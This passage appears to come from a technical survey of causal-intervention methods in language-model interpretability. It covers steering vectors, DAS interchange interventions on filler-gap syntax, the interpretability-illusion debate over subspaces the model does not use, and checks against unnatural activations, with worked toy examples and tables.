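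Later work applied the same approach to personality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues. Each vector is a model's average activations when it displays a trait minus its average activations when it doesn't. Adding a positive multiple of the vector strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it.

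Several studies from 2026 measure the whole response curve. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the strength of five moral concerns, including loyalty and authority, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For all five, a straight line explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in the response, so one slope could summarise each curve.

Other behaviours respond less regularly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three patterns among five traits:

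- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the strength of the edit until the model's output suddenly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, moderate edits made performance worse, and strong ones pushed the model into a different stable behaviour.
- For persistence and risk calibration, stronger edits only suppressed the model's usual habit of asking the user, without putting another action in its place.

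A probe predicted risk calibration better than deference (an R² of 0.795 against 0.737), but only the deference direction redirected the model's behaviour.

The choice of summary statistic matters when the response is not linear in the dose. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) sets the unaltered model at a dose of 0 and the standard intervention at 1, and measures the response with a rank correlation, which doesn't assume linearity. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that a slope fitted across many doses agrees with a ratio measured at one dose only if the response is linear and proportional to the dose, and its measurements don't meet that condition. In the hypothetical example with gpt2, a single full interchange would give about the same value as the fitted slope only because the invented response is almost perfectly linear.

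Unlike these summaries, *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compares the intervention with the behaviour's natural range, by testing edits against prompts meant to induce a feeling. For gratitude, the weakest edit's effect was 0.85 standard deviations smaller than the prompt's, and the strongest edit's was 1.20 larger. For a feeling of lacking control, even the weakest edit had a larger effect than the prompt. The response was graded in both cases. At the strongest setting, the researchers could parse only 72 to 77 per cent of the model's answers.

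Researchers also need to measure something other than the value they changed. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) adjusted the strength of an edit until a model switched its choice at a chosen point in lottery and ultimatum games. In the ultimatum game, the activation's position along a probe direction rose with the chosen switching point, which the paper takes as evidence that the direction captures real preferences. But adding a positive multiple of a direction to an activation always raises its position along that direction, whether or not the model uses the direction, so the evidence that the model responds comes from its choices.

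For filler-gap dependencies, Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, scaled whole attention heads instead of a direction. They multiplied the activations of three heads in Pythia 1B by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and measured how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Accuracy rose with each increase in the factor on most types of filler-gap sentence where the model could still improve.

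Accuracy on islands did not noticeably improve. Perhaps the three heads link a filler to its gap, while other parts of the model determine where that link should fail. In that case, strengthening the link would not help the model reject a question about "baked cookies and won". But the heads aren't specific to filler-gap dependencies, because the same change also improved verb agreement when another phrase separated the subject from its verb.

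### From ordinary questions to coordinated phrases

Boguraev and Mahowald tested whether models use the ordinary link between "what" and a gap when they process coordinated phrases. They trained DAS on sentences without coordination, such as "I saw what she got", which should end with a full stop, and "I saw that she got", which needs an object. They first checked the learned directions on 100 new pairs of the same kind and found strong effects in the block outputs, attention heads and MLPs. The effects in the attention heads appeared at sites just before those in the MLPs, which suggests that attention moves information about the filler and the MLPs then process it.

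They then applied the directions, without further training, to 100 sentence pairs for each of the 33 conjuncts. For example, the base might be "I saw that she went back and got" and the source "I saw what she went back and got". Both sentences contain the same conjunct, so the intervention transfers the difference between "what" and "that". The blocking experiment instead keeps "what" in both sentences and changes the conjunct.

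Finally, they correlated each conjunct's average ODDS with its wh-licensing score and found a high correlation at every position in the phrase. They conclude that models process extraction from coordinated phrases through the same pathways as ordinary questions, and that unacceptable phrases block this mechanism to varying degrees.

### Why part of the correlation is built in

ODDS and the wh-licensing score are closely related quantities, so they would correlate even if the intervention revealed nothing about blocking. Take the "that" sentence as the base and the "what" sentence as the source, and write "obj" for the beginning of an object and "stop" for a full stop. Arora and colleagues' formula becomes

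ODDS = log p(obj | that) − log p(stop | that) + log p\*(stop) − log p\*(obj)

where p\* is the model under intervention. If the intervention reproduces the source's output exactly, p\* can be replaced with the original model's probabilities after "what". In terms of surprisal S, this gives

ODDS = (S(obj | what) − S(obj | that)) − (S(stop | what) − S(stop | that))

The right-hand side is the wh-licensing score. Swapping the base and source gives the same result. If ODDS uses natural logarithms and surprisal uses base 2, a perfect intervention will have an ODDS of 0.69 times the score.

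Copying the last block's entire output at the final token always reproduces the source's prediction. The ODDS for this intervention would therefore correlate perfectly with wh-licensing for any set of phrases, even though the researcher had found no mechanism. The correlation is also perfect if an intervention carries the same fraction of the difference between "what" and "that" in every conjunct, whether that fraction is a tenth or nine tenths.

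The ratio of ODDS to the wh-licensing score is more informative because it measures what fraction of the available difference the intervention produces. The table combines gpt2's real scores for five conjuncts with three invented sets of ODDS values. The ratio is in brackets after each value.

| Conjunct | Wh-licensing score | Constant share | Falling share | Fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.75 | 4.05 (0.60) | 5.40 (0.80) | 4.03 (0.60) |
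| sat back and enjoyed | 5.99 | 3.59 (0.60) | 4.49 (0.75) | 3.80 (0.63) |
| ran out and got | 2.99 | 1.79 (0.60) | 1.20 (0.40) | 2.90 (0.97) |
| read a magazine and enrolled in | 1.97 | 1.18 (0.60) | 0.59 (0.30) | 2.59 (1.31) |
| baked cookies and won | 0.83 | 0.50 (0.60) | 0.17 (0.20) | 2.25 (2.71) |

ODDS correlates with the score at 0.99 or higher in all three cases, but for different reasons. With a constant share, the ordinary filler-gap direction is equally important in every phrase, and unacceptable phrases weaken the total effect of "what". With a falling share, the model relies less on the ordinary direction in unacceptable phrases, and a larger share of the remaining effect bypasses that direction. With a fixed push, the intervention makes a full stop more likely even where "what" barely does, so it is partly forcing the output.

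Ratios are unstable when the score is close to zero, and a few conjuncts have negative scores, such as "ate candy and developed" at −0.76 in gpt2. Fitting a line that predicts ODDS from the score avoids this problem. The constant share would give a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0, and the fixed push would give a slope of 0.3 and an intercept of 2.

The experiment is still informative despite the built-in relationship, because a direction learned from "she got" could have had no effect on "she went back and got", and ODDS would then have been near zero for every conjunct. The transfer is evidence of a shared mechanism, but the correlation adds little evidence that the mechanism is blocked to varying degrees.

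### Transfer between English constructions

The experiment with conjuncts follows a method that Boguraev and colleagues developed in 2025 to compare seven filler-gap constructions. For each construction, they wrote versions with a person or a thing as the filler, and with one or two clauses between the filler and the gap. They trained directions on the block outputs of three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some directions on one construction and tested them on the others, and trained the rest on six constructions and tested them on the seventh.

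They included two controls. One was verb agreement, as in "the boys that the man liked are", which involves a similar distance between words but no gap. In the other, the model predicted a full stop or an object after verbs like "ran" and "liked". This control uses the same continuations as the filler-gap sentences, so a direction that merely made full stops more likely would have a large effect on it.

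In single-clause sentences, transfer to held-out constructions was significantly greater than to either control at every position. Transfer was also stronger between constructions with similar grammar. For example, at the verb, ODDS was about 2.1 higher when both constructions were embedded under the same kind of phrase. Changing the filler from a person to a thing weakened the effect, although both versions have the same structure in syntactic theory.

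Directions learned from common constructions tended to work on rarer ones, but directions learned from other constructions worked less well on common ones. The researchers suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for models to develop robust mechanisms for them, which the models then reuse for rarer ones. Restrictive relative clauses were among the exceptions. They are the most common of the seven constructions, but their directions transferred poorly, perhaps because these clauses share few grammatical properties with the rest.

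Directions learned from one-clause sentences also had little effect in the middle of longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They were effective through the first noun phrase, before anything in the sentence indicates a second clause. The effect fell at "said", then gradually recovered and was clearly above the controls at "liked", where the gap occurs.

To compare constructions, Boguraev and colleagues divided each ODDS by its average on the items used for training. The identity with wh-licensing suggests another benchmark, which is the tested construction's own difference in log odds between filler and no filler. If a direction has an ODDS of 10 on its own construction and 5 on another, its normalised transfer is 0.5. But if the second construction's own difference is only 5, the intervention has reproduced all of it. Low transfer can therefore mean that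 the model uses different mechanisms for the two constructions, or that a filler has less effect on its prediction of a gap in one of them.

Kumon and Yanaka repeated the comparison with a stricter test. Their new sentences differed from the training sentences in vocabulary and template, whereas in the 2025 study some of the words the model had to predict appeared in both the training and test sentences. Directions from DAS did not generalise to the new sentences. Copying a component's full activation gave consistent results, and the same three attention heads stood out across the seven constructions.

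This supports a shared filler-gap mechanism but casts doubt on whether individual DAS directions describe it. The comparison is slightly uneven because copying a full activation involves no training, so it cannot overfit. DAS came closer to the full-activation results when Kumon and Yanaka applied it to single attention heads, which suggests that the choice of component affects how well a learned direction generalises.

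### Transfer between languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the method to fifteen languages and four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions about an object. Not every language has every construction. Chinese, for example, doesn't mark number on verbs. They trained a direction in one language and applied it to the same construction in another, so a direction learned from English "I know what she saw" might be tested on its Italian equivalent.

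Transfer between languages was significantly greater than the effect in two controls, one that used arbitrary continuations such as "dog" and "run" and one that applied each direction to a different construction. The directions also worked with grammatical continuations that hadn't appeared in training, which makes it less likely that they only encoded translations of particular words.

Transfer was weaker between languages that differed more in syntax, at all nine combinations of construction and position. The relationship was strongest at the verb in object questions. This analysis didn't divide ODDS by each language's own effect, but it allowed average ODDS to vary by training language and test language, which partly removes the problem of weak expectations.

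However, similar syntax may not be the cause, because languages with similar syntax also shared more word pieces and related words, and the researchers had too little data to separate these influences. Transfer between languages with different scripts still exceeded the controls, so shared word pieces can't be the whole explanation.

The pattern of common constructions helping rarer ones did not clearly recur. In the one model with public training data, languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer, and they were usually similar to many of the other languages. The correlations between giving and receiving transfer were 0.70 for verb agreement, 0.89 for pronouns and 0.44 for object questions. These correlations come from only 7 to 13 languages, and with seven languages a correlation must exceed 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

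### Interchanges that work in both directions

An average effect can hide that a direction works for some inputs and fails for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for groups of interchangeable inputs. They connect two inputs if an interchange gives the predicted output no matter which is the base and which is the source. The density of the resulting graph is the share of all possible pairs that are connected.

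Two inputs are connected only if interchanges between them succeed in both directions. If interchanges succeed 78 per cent of the time in each direction, and success one way is independent of success the other way, only 61 per cent of pairs will be connected. Li and colleagues then search the graph for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to each group.

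The first test used a version of gpt2 trained to compute "(A and B) or C". At one site, a direction for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The graph showed that the errors weren't random. In one group, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the final answer nearly always matched C. The direction worked within that group because it tracked C rather than the whole formula. Repeating the analysis recovered the intermediate steps that the network used.

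In a second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24 per cent of pairs were connected. Interchanges mostly worked for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for those in between. A classifier that used the model's internal features selected new inputs on which the IIA was 98 per cent.

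The third experiment used the *RAVEL* benchmark's facts about cities and a subspace trained to carry only the city's language. Overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, but it reached about 98 per cent in two groups, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. These high scores are limited evidence that the subspace carries language, because copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would also succeed.

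For the coordinated phrases, a two-way graph would test whether giving "looked down and saw" the position of "baked cookies and won" makes a gap less likely, which the one-way training of the blocking direction leaves out. The 33 conjuncts form 528 pairs. Because wh-licensing is graded, researchers would need a threshold for success, such as requiring each conjunct's score to move at least halfway to the other's. They would also have to leave out pairs with nearly equal scores, which, like pairs of English-speaking cities, would pass with little or no change in the model's behaviour.

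## Subspaces that pass the checks without being used by the model

An intervention along a direction can succeed on new inputs, with any input as the base, and produce graded effects, even if the direction plays no part when the network runs normally. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A toy network

The network takes a number x as input. Its three hidden units have the values h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

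- h₁ is disconnected. It holds x, but the output doesn't depend on it, so overwriting it changes nothing.
- h₂ is dormant. It is 0 for every input, but setting it to 1 would add 2 to the output.
- h₃ carries the signal from input to output.

An interchange along h₃ replaces x with the source's value x′, and the output becomes x′. Now take the direction a = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out h₃ altogether. The base's position along a is x/√2 and the source's is x′/√2. The interchange adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units, so the hidden units become

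((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, for example, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 4 + 1 = 5.

This direction passes all the earlier checks. The algebra holds for every x and x′, so the interchange works on every unseen input. An input's position is x/√2 and its output is x, so position and output correlate perfectly, in the middle of the range as well as at the ends. Moving an input partway changes the output by √2 per unit of position, which is also the rate across unmodified inputs, so the ratio of the two slopes is exactly 1. The interchange also works with either input as the base.

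But h₂ never varies on ordinary inputs, so an input's position along a depends only on h₁. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so the effect of the interchange comes only from h₂. The interchange turns a difference in h₁ into a value of h₂ that the network never produces by itself.

### Name order in gpt2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar arrangement in gpt2, on a task where the model must predict whichever of two names a sentence hasn't repeated. Kevin Wang and others had already traced how gpt2 does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and others found no significant contribution from it.

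Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences that used a new template and new names, objects and places. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the names in the opening clause, so a successful interchange should make gpt2 predict the wrong name.

An MLP multiplies its activations by a weight matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In gpt2 this matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the MLP's output. The researchers could therefore split the MLP direction exactly into a disconnected part and a connected part, and run the interchange along each. For the residual stream, they defined the connected dimensions as those that three of the name-copying heads read when computing where to attend.

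| What the interchange replaces | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| The whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

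Intervening on the MLP direction removes nearly half of gpt2's preference on sentences unlike those in training. Removing the disconnected part eliminates more than two thirds of this effect, although that part has no effect alone. Copying the whole MLP activation, which should also copy any information about name order, makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. As in the toy network, the disconnected part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part does. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture is most effective when one direction is disconnected and the other dormant, and the two parts here are close to equal, with lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75.

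They then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were as large as the real one's. They kept the real MLP in place and added only the change that the interchange made to the random MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the preference even more than the original. A random MLP has learned nothing, so the effect seems to depend more on where the MLP is than on what it has learned.

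They expect such directions in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its activations differ with the information passing through, and this difference largely remains in the disconnected dimensions. Its output matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later components read. DAS only has to combine a disconnected direction that varies with the information and a direction that changes what later components read.

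Using more dimensions doesn't avoid the problem. Intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the preference by 62 per cent. When Makelov and colleagues split each of its basis vectors into a connected and a disconnected part and copied the two sets of parts separately, the reduction fell to 17 per cent. The same procedure barely changed the effect of a 100-dimensional residual-stream subspace, which was 190 per cent before and 200 per cent after.

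### Further evidence for the residual-stream direction

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the whole activation has a similar effect. Makelov and colleagues add evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the effect:

- The direction has 91 per cent of its length in the 192 dimensions that the three name-copying heads read, whereas a random direction would have about half.
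- Its cosine similarity with the gradient of those heads' attention, the direction that most strongly shifts attention from one name to the other, is 0.78. For two random directions it would typically be about 0.03.
- Of all the attention heads and MLPs, only the heads that Wang and others had identified as writing the signal contribute differently to it for the two name orders.

An interchange along the gradient direction reduced the preference by 111.5 per cent. This direction was not trained to make an interchange succeed, so its effect is harder to attribute to the search.

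Intervening on the residual stream also helps because it is a bottleneck, so information from earlier layers at the last token can't bypass the intervention. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) gives this as one reason to trust its interventions. Another is that its method chooses subspaces for their statistical independence from one another, not for their effect on the output.

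But the residual stream can also contain subspaces that pass the checks without being used by the model, such as the parasite features of Sutter and colleagues. In their example, the direction for plural verbs varies normally from sentence to sentence, so a search for dormant directions, which don't vary on ordinary text, would miss it.

### Directions for single facts

Makelov and colleagues also tested 40 pairs of facts in GPT2-XL, a larger version of gpt2. For instance, they used the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" to train a direction in an MLP that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These directions often changed the answer, but their connected parts alone did not, and copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

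This may explain why other researchers found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention almost completely fails without the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

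### The reply by the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in disconnected dimensions as well as connected ones, so a good direction will often include some of both. In their view, we learn something about how the network represents information by finding such a direction.

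They also point out that the toy network can be described in more than one way. Its activation has a component of x/√2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which contributes x to the output, and an equal component along (1, −1, 0)/√2, which contributes −x. h₃ contributes another x, so the output is x − x + x = x. In this description, the suspicious direction is always active, and the second direction cancels its contribution.

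Makelov and colleagues had made a similar point by rotating the axes. With new axes along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3, the hidden units are (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The first axis now carries the signal, the second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't show that h₃ is the true carrier. They answer that a similar rotation in gpt2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, although these are separate parts of the model. They also doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly, and the result with the random MLP suggests that the direction would exist even without learned cancellation.

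Wu and colleagues then apply the connected-part test to h₃, which both sides regard as the intended direction. The output depends on the hidden units only through 2h₂ + h₃, so the connected part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1). For h₃, this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an interchange with this vector has only 20 per cent of the full effect. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the right direction.

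The figure is low because (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, and the interchange formula requires a length of 1. The vector appears twice in the formula, so rescaling it divides the effect by 0.45², or 0.2, which restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales both parts. They say this makes the supposed illusion larger, but in the toy network rescaling removes it.

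| Direction | Effect | Effect of its connected part | The same, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 100% | 40% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the test rates the suspicious direction above the intended one, and with rescaling, both pass. The toy network can't settle the dispute because its output is a single number, so every direction that affects the output has the same connected part after rescaling. The MLP in gpt2 has 768 connected dimensions, so a connected part can keep or lose most of its effect. The original code rescales, so the drop from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent isn't due to the vector's length.

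Other objections concern the experiments. The MLP direction made gpt2 predict the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, on a task the model normally gets right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant, and a researcher who relied on IIA would not have been misled. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so changing one of them rarely flips the answer, even if its contribution is real.

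Wu and colleagues also criticise the percentage reduction as a measure. If an intervention lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the preference falls by 50 per cent but the prediction stays the same. This is a fair warning, but gpt2's preference was much stronger to begin with. Reducing a preference of 3.5 by 46.7 per cent lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from 33 to about 6.5. On ODDS, the score that Boguraev and Mahowald use, the effect is about 1.6. A study that reported only ODDS could therefore treat the MLP direction as a serious candidate for the model's mechanism.

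The objection to the single-fact experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair, so it only had to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues expect that many directions could do this but few would work for other facts. The results show that such a direction can change an answer, but unlike the name-order results, they provide little evidence about DAS when researchers train it on many items and test it on others.

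The two groups disagree more about terminology than about gpt2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment and got an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order.

### Comparing a direction with the whole component

Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect is a reference for that of a learned direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if the output responds linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A direction can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining dimensions move the output the opposite way. Under this approximation, the rest of the MLP activation in the name-order experiment contributes −8 − 46.7 = −54.7 per cent (the whole's effect minus the direction's),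 and the rest of the residual-stream activation contributes −17.1 per cent. Both directions have a larger effect than the whole activation, but the whole activation fails to move the output the right way only in the MLP.

Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. They found that DAS with a cross-entropy loss, the version Boguraev and Mahowald use, had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most sites inside the network. At some of these sites, copying the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to reward matching the effect the network itself produces.

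In the toy network, the activations vary along (1, 0, 1) and the output responds to (0, 2, 1). A search for the direction with the largest effect would find the one halfway between these two. An interchange along it moves the output (√2 × √5 + 1)/2 = 2.08 times as far as it should. Comparison with an interchange of the whole activation would show that this effect is too large, but it would not rule out (1, 1, 0)/√2, whose effect is exactly right. An excessive effect is therefore a reason to suspect a direction, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

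### Activations the model never produces

Ordinary inputs never produce the activation (3, 2, 1) in the toy network, because they always give h₂ = 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how common such activations are and when they matter. Suppose a class's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. The paper proves that swapping coordinates can produce unnatural activations for every convex shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

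It also measured three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was Boundless DAS, one added the average difference between two classes, and one replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

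Unnatural activations can be harmless. For example, a change confined to dimensions disconnected from the next layer has no effect on that layer. If later layers respond only to whether each value is positive or negative, an unusual combination of values has no effect on them as long as the signs stay the same. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the model's answer may still affect the steps that produce it.

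An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to its harm, as the toy network shows. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, an interchange along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural activation. An interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer, at 2.45, but its entire effect comes through the dormant unit, which the interchange along h₃ leaves at 0.

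The paper's main harmful example is a small network with three units that output 0 whenever their input is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of the three units is positive. For class B, all three are 0. The third unit is also 0 for class A and computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ from the layer below. The natural activations of that layer are

| Class | First case | Second case | Average |
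|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0.5) |

Adding the difference between the averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit is now 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the other two are 0, so the network outputs A using a unit that is never active for natural inputs of either class. Computing this difference involved no search, so avoiding DAS doesn't remove the risk. The paper also describes interventions that look correct in one context but, in another, make the network output a third class that it wouldn't output unaltered.

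As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty to the DAS loss:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × (½|ĥ − c|² − ½cos(ĥ, c))

Here ĥ is the altered activation, c is the average of natural activations that have the intended values, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. In the toy network with a source of 5, c is (5, 0, 5). The squared distance from c is 24 after an interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2, 16 along h₃, and 0 along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The penalty therefore favours the direction in which the network's activations naturally vary.

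With Boundless DAS in a large language model, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 0.99 in both cases. It also improved accuracy when the researchers applied the learned directions to a different group of classes. However, they tested this version only in simple settings and warn that smaller distances don't rule out hidden pathways.

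Researchers can also check for unnatural activations after training. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the altered activations in Gemma 3 had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within the natural range. Copying activations recovered 24.3 per cent of the model's stated confidence at the token of interest but −1.4 per cent at a control token, where the changes were about as large. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the recovery at the token of interest.

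An intervention can push an activation far outside its natural range along one direction while barely changing its overall similarity to the original. For example, if an activation has a length of 100, moving it by 5 along a perpendicular dormant direction leaves a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. If natural activations vary along that direction with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the move is 50 standard deviations. Researchers should therefore compare intervened activations with natural ones along the dimensions that produce the effect, as well as comparing whole activations.

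### What the conjunct study would need

Boguraev and Mahowald train directions at three kinds of site, and a direction the model does not use could succeed at each kind for a different reason. They do not report a whole-component comparison or a connected-part test.

| Site | How an unused direction could have an effect | Component tests |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | It turns a difference in disconnected dimensions into movement along a dormant direction | Copy the whole MLP activation, run the interchange along the rescaled connected part, and repeat the search with random MLP weights |
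| Attention heads before mixing | It combines a difference in one head with a steering direction in another | Copy the outputs of all the heads, then repeat the search with one head left out at a time |
| Block output | It combines directions that the model uses for different purposes | Copy the whole activation, identify the heads that read the token, and check whether the conjuncts differ along the dimensions they read |

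These tests matter most for the MLP results. With ordinary questions, Boguraev and Mahowald found effects more widely in MLPs than in attention heads, which they took as a sign that the MLPs process the information that attention moves. But Makelov and colleagues' argument predicts a similar pattern even if the MLPs do nothing. Once attention has added the information to the residual stream, DAS should be able to find an effective direction in every MLP between that point and the next component that reads the information.

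The control with flipped labels gives some protection against such subspaces. If the model responds equally in both directions, subtracting the control leaves only the effect of copying the whole activation, so the MLP direction for name order would score about zero. But the control can't show that the model uses the direction. In the toy network, the best directions for the original and flipped labels score 2.08 and 1.08, and the difference of 1 is the correct total effect, although neither direction is h₃.

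Testing each attention head alone could wrongly reject a real mechanism. Wu and colleagues found an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0 for every individual head in layer 8 of gpt2, although the heads together carried name order. Leaving out heads 6 and 10 lowered the combined score most, which agrees with earlier work by Wang and others. The attention output matrix in gpt2 also has as many inputs as outputs, so it may have no exactly disconnected dimensions, and the connected-part test may not apply.

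Later tokens can still attend directly to "baked" and "cookies", so copying the whole block output at "and" might have little effect even if the model uses the information there. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measure how much effect a region adds when they copy it together with another region of the same layer. Here, researchers could copy the activations at "cookies" and "and" together, then subtract the effect of copying the one at "cookies" alone.

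A connected-part test at "and" would also differ from the one for name order, whose signal lies at the last token and controls where that token attends. Activations at "and" affect the final prediction only when heads at later tokens attend to "and" and copy information from it, so the relevant dimensions are those that determine how much the heads attend to "and" and what they copy. One head in gpt2 can read up to 128 such dimensions, so six heads could cover all 768 and leave no disconnected part. Researchers would therefore first have to identify the few heads that matter, for instance by blocking each head's attention to "and" in turn and measuring how much of the 5.03 ODDS effect at layer 6 disappears.

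Another check is to compare the learned direction with the gradient of the log odds between a full stop and "the". If the conjuncts naturally differ along the gradient and an interchange along it also has a large effect, the learned direction is less likely to be a product of the search. The penalty for unnatural activations can also be strengthened, with c as the average activation of the extractable conjuncts at "and". The direction found by the search should then approach the difference between the two class averages. If the causal effect largely disappears before the direction gets there, the effect probably depends on movement that doesn't occur between natural activations.

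In the MLPs, researchers can also apply the connected-part test to graded behaviour. A conjunct's position along an MLP direction is the sum of contributions from the direction's disconnected and connected parts, and researchers can correlate each contribution with the wh-licensing scores of the 17 intermediate conjuncts. If only the disconnected part's contribution correlates with the scores, the MLP contains information about the order of the conjuncts, but the direction's connected part doesn't pass it on to the rest of the model.
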